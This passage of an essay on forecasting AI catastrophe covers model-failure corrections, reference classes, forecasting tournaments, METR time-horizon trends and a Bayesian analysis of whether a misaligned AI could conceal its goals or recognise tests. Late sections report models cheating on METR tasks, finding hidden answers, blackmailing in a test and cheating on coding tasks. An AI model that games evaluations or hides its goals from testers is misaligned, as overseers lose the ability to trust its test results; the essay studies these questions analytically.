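Another economist, William Nordhaus, objected that the infinite result comes from extreme assumptions about near-total ruin. They imply that society would pay almost any price to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of losing all consumption, and people don't behave that way towards other remote dangers. This is a strong objection to the infinite result, but it doesn't help the economist choose between 1 in a billion and 1 in 11,000. A prior that put an upper limit on the spread would remove the power-law tail, but eleven measurements can't show whether such a limit exists.

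### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations take some model for granted, and the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how this affects very small probabilities. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

A safety study that puts the risk at one in a billion provides only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The total is then

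0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the study's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more impressive calculation would make no difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once put the chance of a disaster from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. With the same two guesses about flaws, the total would still be one in a million.

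Retractions and medical errors give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. To make it easier to estimate how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues divide the question into whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct.

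Evidence for P(X | not-A), the risk if the argument fails, is much harder to find. This is the probability a person would assign to the danger without the argument, so it is a prior. If she puts it at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about 2 in a billion.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. They reply that when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also respond to the worry that no argument can be free of possible flaws by pointing out that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls from one in a million to about 2 in a billion. Astronomers have something close to two independent arguments when they compare fireball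 records with telescope counts, although the two methods share some physics.

The correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but there is a 40% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 56%.

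## Reference classes and expert forecasts

The 5% in that example is the risk if the argument fails, and a forecaster needs some basis for that number. She will often look at how frequently the outcome occurred in similar cases, which are her reference class. Choosing a reference class is hard because every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

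Car insurers face a mild version of the reference-class problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an insurer estimating a driver's risk might start with accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class to drivers of the same age or with the same type of car. A narrower class resembles the driver more closely but contains fewer accidents. The insurer has enough claims to find out which classes predict well, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of class might change the estimate by only 20% or so.

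Data are less useful to political forecasters. By 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Each class has its own frequency, and a single outcome in Greece would hardly show which one a forecaster should have used.

### Candidate classes for advanced AI

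Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for estimating the chance that an AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. The table gives his estimates for the first 50 years after such an AI arrives.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species that encountered a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
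| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The average in the first row is more than 1,000 times the average in the last. Two people could agree on every fact about mammoths, car recalls and asteroids and still choose different rows. Better data on mammoths wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether an advanced AI is more like a new species or a new car.

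The choice of reference class also matters within a row. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only newly intelligent species in the class, the rate is 50%. The same extinctions give an average of about 6% across the eight living species of great ape, because Freitas-Groff knows of none that the other seven caused, and 0.1% across all 450 or so primate species.

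For threatening inventions he uses the Jeffreys prior. None of these inventions has caused human extinction, so after n of them the estimate is ½/(1 + n). This gives 6.3% when counting seven broad categories of invention and 0.6% when counting eighty separate inventions, which are roughly the ends of his range. With Laplace's prior, the same counts would give 11% and 1.2%.

Freitas-Groff then combines the classes, using weights that he describes as partly intuitive. The arithmetic average is about 4% and the geometric average about 0.03%. Low estimates have much more influence on a geometric average than on an arithmetic one, which high estimates dominate. For example, the arithmetic average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and their geometric average is about 0.1%. Across different ways of interpreting and combining the classes, his estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

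Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's precedent with one of its own. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. He says that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates can still indicate a reasonable range. He adds that the exercise shows which precedents someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. For example, people should worry more about AI if they give more weight to what humans did to other animals.

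The last point seems right, and it is the survey's most useful result. The claim about a reasonable range is weaker, since the range depends on who wrote the list. Giving five more natural hazards their own rows, with equal weight, would lower both averages without adding any information about AI. Freitas-Groff offers his numbers only as a starting point and encourages readers to change the weights.

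### What else could justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction has no usable reference class. They accept that no event has a uniquely correct class and that AI extinction differs from other events only in degree. But they think the main uncertainties are whether people will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about either.

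A forecaster can sometimes do without past cases if she has a reliable theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes works out that a suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. By counting busts, he can calculate that he has a two-thirds chance of catching the man that night. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs as much as the human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions are correct, they don't help predict whether people would lose control of such an AI.

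This leaves forecasters with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor say produces probabilities that are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that even with a good model, part of the estimate would be guesswork, because the probability that a model fails can't be calculated from the model itself.

The precedents are still some evidence, though. Many arguments for AI risk rely on general claims about intelligent agents, such as that they tend to acquire resources whatever their goals are. As Freitas-Groff says, these claims also apply to intelligent animals, so the history of apes and humans tests them to some extent. But a weak test supports a wide range of probabilities at best, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to precise figures.

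Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, and they are reasons to trust a high estimate less. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside most reasons for thinking the figures are too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

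### Can scores expose an inflated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's good scores on other questions can't justify trusting that forecaster's estimates of very small probabilities. For other estimates, good scores might justify trust even if the forecaster can't explain the number.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, and F always reports it. G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F, the better forecaster, would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better score than G under the logarithmic score (log loss). Under the Brier score, which squares the distance between forecast and outcome, F would need about a trillion.

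These numbers are so large for two reasons. First, if ε is G's lower limit, only a fraction ε of the events fall below it, and G's average loss on those events is only about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Second, F and G are answering different questions, so they don't share the same luck, and luck affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does. The number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

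F and G are much easier to compare if they answer the same questions. Their scores are then identical on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, so most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 to 150,000 questions are enough under either rule, though only one in a hundred of these concerns an event with a true probability below 1% and so helps to tell F and G apart. A test with only such events would need perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 questions.

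Overestimation is even easier to detect when a forecaster says 1% and the true probability is one in a million. If she assigns 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, her forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that result, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable". Existing tournaments can't detect it well, but a tournament that asked hundreds of questions about rare events could.

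Choosing those 300 events is the harder task. Anyone can write questions about absurd invasions that won't happen, but a forecaster might give each one a probability of one in a million and still give AI catastrophe 1%. We could judge her skill with AI questions from her answers about invasions only if the two kinds of question were similar enough. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the forecaster's record instead of the event.

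Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range. Suppose she thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right. Her best report under either scoring rule is the average, about 0.5%. That is near the top of her range, but she should also bet using that probability, so the rule hasn't made her exaggerate.

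### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get careful judgements despite these problems. It had 169 participants, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Rose Hadshar explains, in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that the participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations.

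The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and was scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The method assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth, so the truth is the best guide to what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this assumption holds for AI, where effort may uncover little evidence. They also warn that the published medians could become an anchor for any later tournament. Participants who all started with the same mistaken prior could predict one another perfectly even though their forecasts were wrong.

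These were the median forecasts about AI for 2100. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, according to the top fifth in reciprocal scoring | 0.24% | 0.088% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter at 12% or more. Hadshar cautions against inferring from the low figures in the last row that better forecasters worry less. Only five experts were in that top group. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them may already have known one another's views from earlier discussions.

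The method of asking may also matter. People tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until asked about it, and then give it too much weight, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a notice about plans for further research. A figure like 0.38% could therefore partly reflect the organisers' decision to ask the question.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views, despite having months to argue and incentives to share their best arguments. Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. When respondents to a survey after the tournament were told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts'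 rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, says that people who debate these risks already rely on unstated forecasts, and that the tournament made some starting points explicit. He adds that both the superforecasters and the experts might be wrong.

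### What the two sides disagreed about

The 20% and 0.12% quoted earlier for concerned and sceptical forecasters come from the Institute's 2023 follow-up study on why the gap persisted. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

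Those final figures followed initial forecasts of 25% from the concerned group and 0.10% from the sceptics. The ratio between the two groups' odds therefore fell from about 333 to 208, although many participants said the arguments weren't why they changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The forecasters were therefore predicting that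 most of their disagreement would remain after several years of evidence.

The two groups agreed more on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

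The two groups based these dates on different precedents. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived, where Freitas-Groff also found his highest rates. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

One reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' summary suggested that this last difference resulted from the debate itself. Sceptics can say that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come. Another reader agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. That prior is reasonable, but it also depends on a choice of reference class. Someone who sees predictions about AI as the latest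 in a series of failed prophecies will apply it more strictly than someone who sees AI as a new species.

### How the shorter-range forecasts have fared

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

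| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But better language models would raise all four results together, so the true factor is much smaller. The outcomes are also evidence about how fast AI is improving, and the earlier surveys suggest that differing views on this explain only part of the disagreement about danger. Even when the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, they put the probability of extinction at 1%.

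Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use these results to judge the long-range forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100. The accuracy scores therefore favour neither the 3% estimate nor the 0.38% one. This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-range forecasts, since 38 questions are a small sample and nobody knows the right answers for 2100.

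The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for which it surveys 339 experts on computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly every month. These additional forecasts should let the Institute measure who predicts AI progress well, although it would still have no resolved forecasts of extinction.

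### Trusting the track record

The post *Why empiricists should believe in AI risk* argues that people who trust only data should accept superforecasters' estimates, because the superforecasters' good record is empirical evidence. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2.1%. If about 2% of the events they give a 2% chance do happen, an empiricist should believe that figure, even if the superforecasters reached it by speculation.

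The post gives little evidence for the 2% figure. In a footnote, its author admits that more research was needed and cites a chart that "sort of suggests" it. Even if the claim is correct, it describes an average over many questions, and an average can hide large errors. Suppose forecasters give a 2% chance to each of 1,000 events, of which 900 are political events with a true rate of 1% and 100 are technological events with a true rate of 11%. About 9 of the political events and 11 of the technological events will happen, for a total of 20, or 2%. The forecasters are perfectly calibrated overall, but their forecasts are twice the true rate for politics and less than a fifth of it for technology.

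Most of the forecasting record comes from politics and economics. According to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, the Good Judgment Project studied more than a million forecasts from four tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. A typical question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. But the forecasts concerned only about 500 events, so there are only about 500 outcomes for checking calibration, and only some of those events would have had forecasts near 2%.

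To apply this record to AI, the empiricist has to assume that an AI catastrophe is like a random draw from all the events to which superforecasters give 2%. This is another choice of reference class. She could just as well choose "superforecasters' forecasts about AI", where they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four outcomes in the table, or "forecasts about events decades away", for which there is hardly any record. People make the same assumption when they bet on Wolpert's Professor Smith, whose methods have usually done better. The assumption may be true, but the record on Russian elections can't establish it.

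The post fairly criticizes self-described empiricists who treat the risk as zero because there are no data, since zero is itself a forecast, and a very confident one. It also claims strong evidence that relying on superforecasters works better than assuming zero, but the tournament gives this little support. On the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" would have done well for the same reason, so its success wouldn't be evidence that the risk is zero either.

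A reader could give the record partial weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that superforecasters' calibration carries over to AI. If her own estimate is 0.01%, she ends up at about 1%, and if it is 20%, she ends up at 11%. The record brings the two estimates much closer together, but her original estimate still gets half the weight, and she had to supply the 50% herself.

Tetlock has been careful about how far his results extend. The essayist Nassim Taleb and several co-authors accused proponents of superforecasting of wrongly presenting it as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this had never been the goal. They had wanted to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that would resolve quickly.

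## What present AI systems show about later ones

It may take decades to learn whether a forecast of AI catastrophe was right, but new AI systems appear every few months, and researchers can measure their capabilities and observe their behavior. These observations are evidence about a later catastrophe only if later systems continue some pattern found in present ones, and people disagree about which pattern will continue.

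### Extending the trend in task length

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI can do. Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. In its original paper (2025), METR defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, then

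horizon after t days = 320 minutes × 2^(t / doubling time)

METR gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins. The last column extends each of them for two years.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon two years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1,600 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two working weeks, and 1,600 hours is most of a working year. Measurement error matters less than the choice of trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. This range extrapolates to 37–160 hours on the slowest trend and roughly 860–3,700 hours on the fastest, so the two forecasts don't overlap.

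The doubling times also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The set now has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the times for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The slowest trend implied that Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 7 hours, and the fastest implied about 9.6 hours. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result fits both trends.

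In January, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours. By March, that seemed much too conservative to her, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour measurement literally, but she still thought it called for revising her forecast. Her METR colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee concludes that the recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

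By May the best model had a task-completion time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks, so those tasks could not have shown whether a model had reached a horizon of 70 hours or 1,600.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

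### Why the trend needs a theory

A forecaster choosing between 70 hours and 1,600 needs a view about what causes the growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast recent rate to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Developers have been devoting a growing share of their computing power to this training. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when that share will be too large to rise much further.

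There is also a reason to expect growth to speed up, which is that AI may be helping to build better AI. METR spent from August to October 2026 examining this at Anthropic. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. (Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.)

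METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Norton thinks background facts can justify an extrapolation, but outsiders can't examine many of the relevant facts in this case.

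### Benchmark tasks and real work

A horizon of 1,600 hours would not necessarily mean that an AI could replace an employee for most of a year. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. A computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, and that the tasks cover only software.

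Internal data from OpenAI support these criticisms. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) finish its research tasks unaided.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR had measured a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on its benchmark. Success also varied by kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

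Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. The first claim looks right. The second is less clear, because the agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). At that modest level of success, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's slowest trend. Naam requires 80% success, and by that stricter standard he finds much slower growth than the forecasts predicted.

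Even a perfect forecast of the length of tasks AI can complete would leave out most of what determines the risk of catastrophe. An AI that can do a year's work might use that ability only as its users intend. To predict what later systems will do, people look at how present ones behave.

### Yudkowsky's Ponzi dialogue

Most AI models are helpful to most users. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), Yudkowsky uses a story about fraud to argue that this doesn't justify inferring that more powerful models will be helpful too.

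A Spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated points out that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman and asked for their money got back 144% of their investment after two years. He tells the audience to trust this record and ignore theories about Bankman's motives. An Epistemologist replies that the record covers only past investors, so predicting what future investors will get requires some theory. One theory is that Bankman invests wisely and honestly. Another is that he pays early investors with later investors' money. Both predict the same record, and nobody has observed whether Bankman is honest.

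Yudkowsky draws a more practical conclusion from this argument than Hume did. When two theories explain the record equally well, people have to ask which is more probable given everything else they know, such as how hard it is to earn 20% every year. He accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes right. For example, physicists who have always measured the same mass for the electron should expect to get the same result again, because they know of nothing inside an electron that could change its mass.

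The dialogue then turns to AI and sketches five stages, which Yudkowsky calls oversimplified:

1. Models behave well because they are too simple to consider doing otherwise.
2. Models sometimes talk about harming people, and companies train them to stop talking about it.
3. Models have more coherent goals, but training can still suppress the visible signs of bad ones.
4. Models understand what their developers want to see and show it to them.
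5. Models calculate that they would win if they acted against humanity, and then they act.

If this is roughly right, good behaviour in the early stages is no guide to the last one.

Many readers complained that the Spokesperson in Yudkowsky's dialogue is a caricature. One LessWrong reviewer looked for people who had argued in 2024 that AI would never kill everyone because it hadn't done so yet, and found none. One can also reject Bankman's offer on purely empirical grounds, since most people who have promised such returns were frauds, but this requires choosing "people who promise such returns" as the reference class instead of "Bankman's past investors". The record of Bankman's payments doesn't determine that choice. So Yudkowsky is unfair to the people he mocks, but the complaint doesn't refute his point that every prediction needs a theory.

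### The Mechanize essay

Another commenter cited *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) as a real example of the Spokesperson's argument. All three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the question. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

Barnett and colleagues are replying to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce AIs with alien preferences, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, and do not demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. They call a theory that makes no predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

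Barnett and colleagues also think the existing evidence counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that developers trained these models to sound friendly, so their friendliness is little evidence of their underlying motives. Barnett and colleagues object that this reply would justify any suspicion. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

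The analogy to a coworker who brings cookies is persuasive because people know a great deal about coworkers. Suppose one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, and poisoners bring cookies ten times as often as other people do. The probability that a coworker with cookies is a poisoner is still only about one in a million, entirely because of the low prior. Nobody has a comparable record for AIs that are more capable than people. Barnett and colleagues may be right that hostile motives are improbable in such AIs, but the analogy provides no estimate of that probability.

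Barnett and colleagues' argument about observed bad behaviour is stronger, because it compares what two theories predict. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists cases such as a model that blackmailed someone in a test, a chatbot that praised Hitler and a model that cheated on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say "alien drives" would produce such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, hate and cheat, so "human drives" explain the list better.

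The LessWrong reviewer thought this comparison set them apart from the Spokesperson, who refuses to discuss theories at all. He suggested two replies to it. The first is that an alien that wanted to persuade or threaten people would use human language, so its behaviour wouldn't look completely alien. The second is that some observed behaviour is strange by human standards, such as models' responses to certain adversarial inputs. A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum version made a simpler objection, that a human who became superintelligent might also be dangerous. If so, showing that AIs have human drives wouldn't show that they are safe.

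Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's claim that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligent AI safe. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Microsoft is in a similar position today, in that nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. During that period, developers could find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The expectation of a long period is a substantive assumption about how capability will grow, and a forecaster who expects AI to rapidly automate its own development will give it less weight.

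### Falsifiable compared with what?

Defenders of the doom argument reply that a theory can be falsified only relative to another theory that predicts something different. People who expected general-purpose AI this century made a risky prediction compared with people who thought it was impossible, and the evidence has favoured them. But someone who expects very capable AI to kill everyone and someone who expects equally capable AI to be harmless may predict the same next five years, in which case the charge of unfalsifiability counts equally against both views.

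Critics answer that a single catastrophe would refute the claim that no AI will ever cause one, while no number of years without a catastrophe could refute the claim that an AI will cause one some day.

Likelihood ratios explain this difference. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Epistemologist imagines a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks will always land heads. A single tail would refute "always heads", while no sequence of tosses would strictly refute the fair-coin theory. But each head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads", the bolder theory. If only one coin in a million always lands heads, though, that theory still has a probability of only about 0.1% after ten heads in a row.

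A theory that predicts catastrophe within a set period also loses some support with each year that passes without one. Suppose a theory puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, spread evenly over 75 years, and its rival puts it at zero. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 88% on the first theory and 100% on the second. Someone who began at 50% between the two should now give the first theory 47%. The theory can be falsified, but only slowly. A theory with no date avoids this loss, and the charge by Barnett and colleagues is fair for that version.

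### Systems that could conceal their goals

Much of the dispute comes down to one likelihood, the probability that a misaligned AI would behave well while people are testing it. ("Misaligned" here means that it has goals its developers would reject if they knew about them.)

Suppose an aligned system has a 95% chance of behaving well throughout a series of tests. A misaligned system that can't conceal its goals has a 20% chance. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability of misalignment then sees good behaviour:

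posterior odds = (20 / 80) × (0.20 / 0.95) ≈ 0.053, or a probability of 5%

Now suppose a misaligned system could conceal its goals and would behave well 90% of the time:

posterior odds = (20 / 80) × (0.90 / 0.95) ≈ 0.237, or a probability of 19%

The same result on the same tests is strong evidence in the first case and almost no evidence in the second. Barnett and colleagues reason as if present systems are like the first case, while Yudkowsky's fourth stage is the second.

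The table adds a forecaster who thinks a misaligned system has a 50% chance of being able to conceal its goals, and shows what each forecaster should conclude from bad behaviour. All start with a probability of 20%.

| Could a misaligned system conceal its goals? | After good behaviour | After bad behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 5% | 80% |
| Equally likely either way | 13% | 69% |
| Yes | 19% | 33% |

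For the forecaster in the middle row, good behaviour makes misalignment less probable, but it also raises the chance that a system, if misaligned, is the kind that can hide it to 82%. Bad behaviour lowers that chance to 11%. A developer who catches a system misbehaving therefore has reason to worry more about its goals but less about its ability to hide them.

Repeating the tests may help little, because a system that can recognise and pass one test can probably pass nine more like it.

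Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It directly affects the disputed likelihood that a misaligned system would behave well in a test. Suppose such a system behaves well 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 30% of tests, good behaviour in one test lowers the forecaster's probability of misalignment from 20% to about 10%. If it recognises 80% of them, the probability falls only to 17%. Measuring how often a system recognises tests therefore provides useful evidence, though it doesn't show whether the system would exploit that recognition.

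All of this concerns the system being tested, but a forecast also needs a link to later systems. Suppose a future, more powerful system has a 15% chance of being misaligned if the present one is aligned, and a 60% chance if it is not. Before any tests, the forecaster gives a 24% probability that the future system is misaligned. Good behaviour in tests lowers this to 17% if the present system can't conceal its goals, but leaves it at about 24% if it can. The 15% and 60% figures are substantive assumptions that tests of the present system can't provide.

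### What testers and developers have seen

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test or used methods that the task forbade. In one case it found hidden information about the expected answer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR cautions that the prompts in a test can also influence how often a model cheats.

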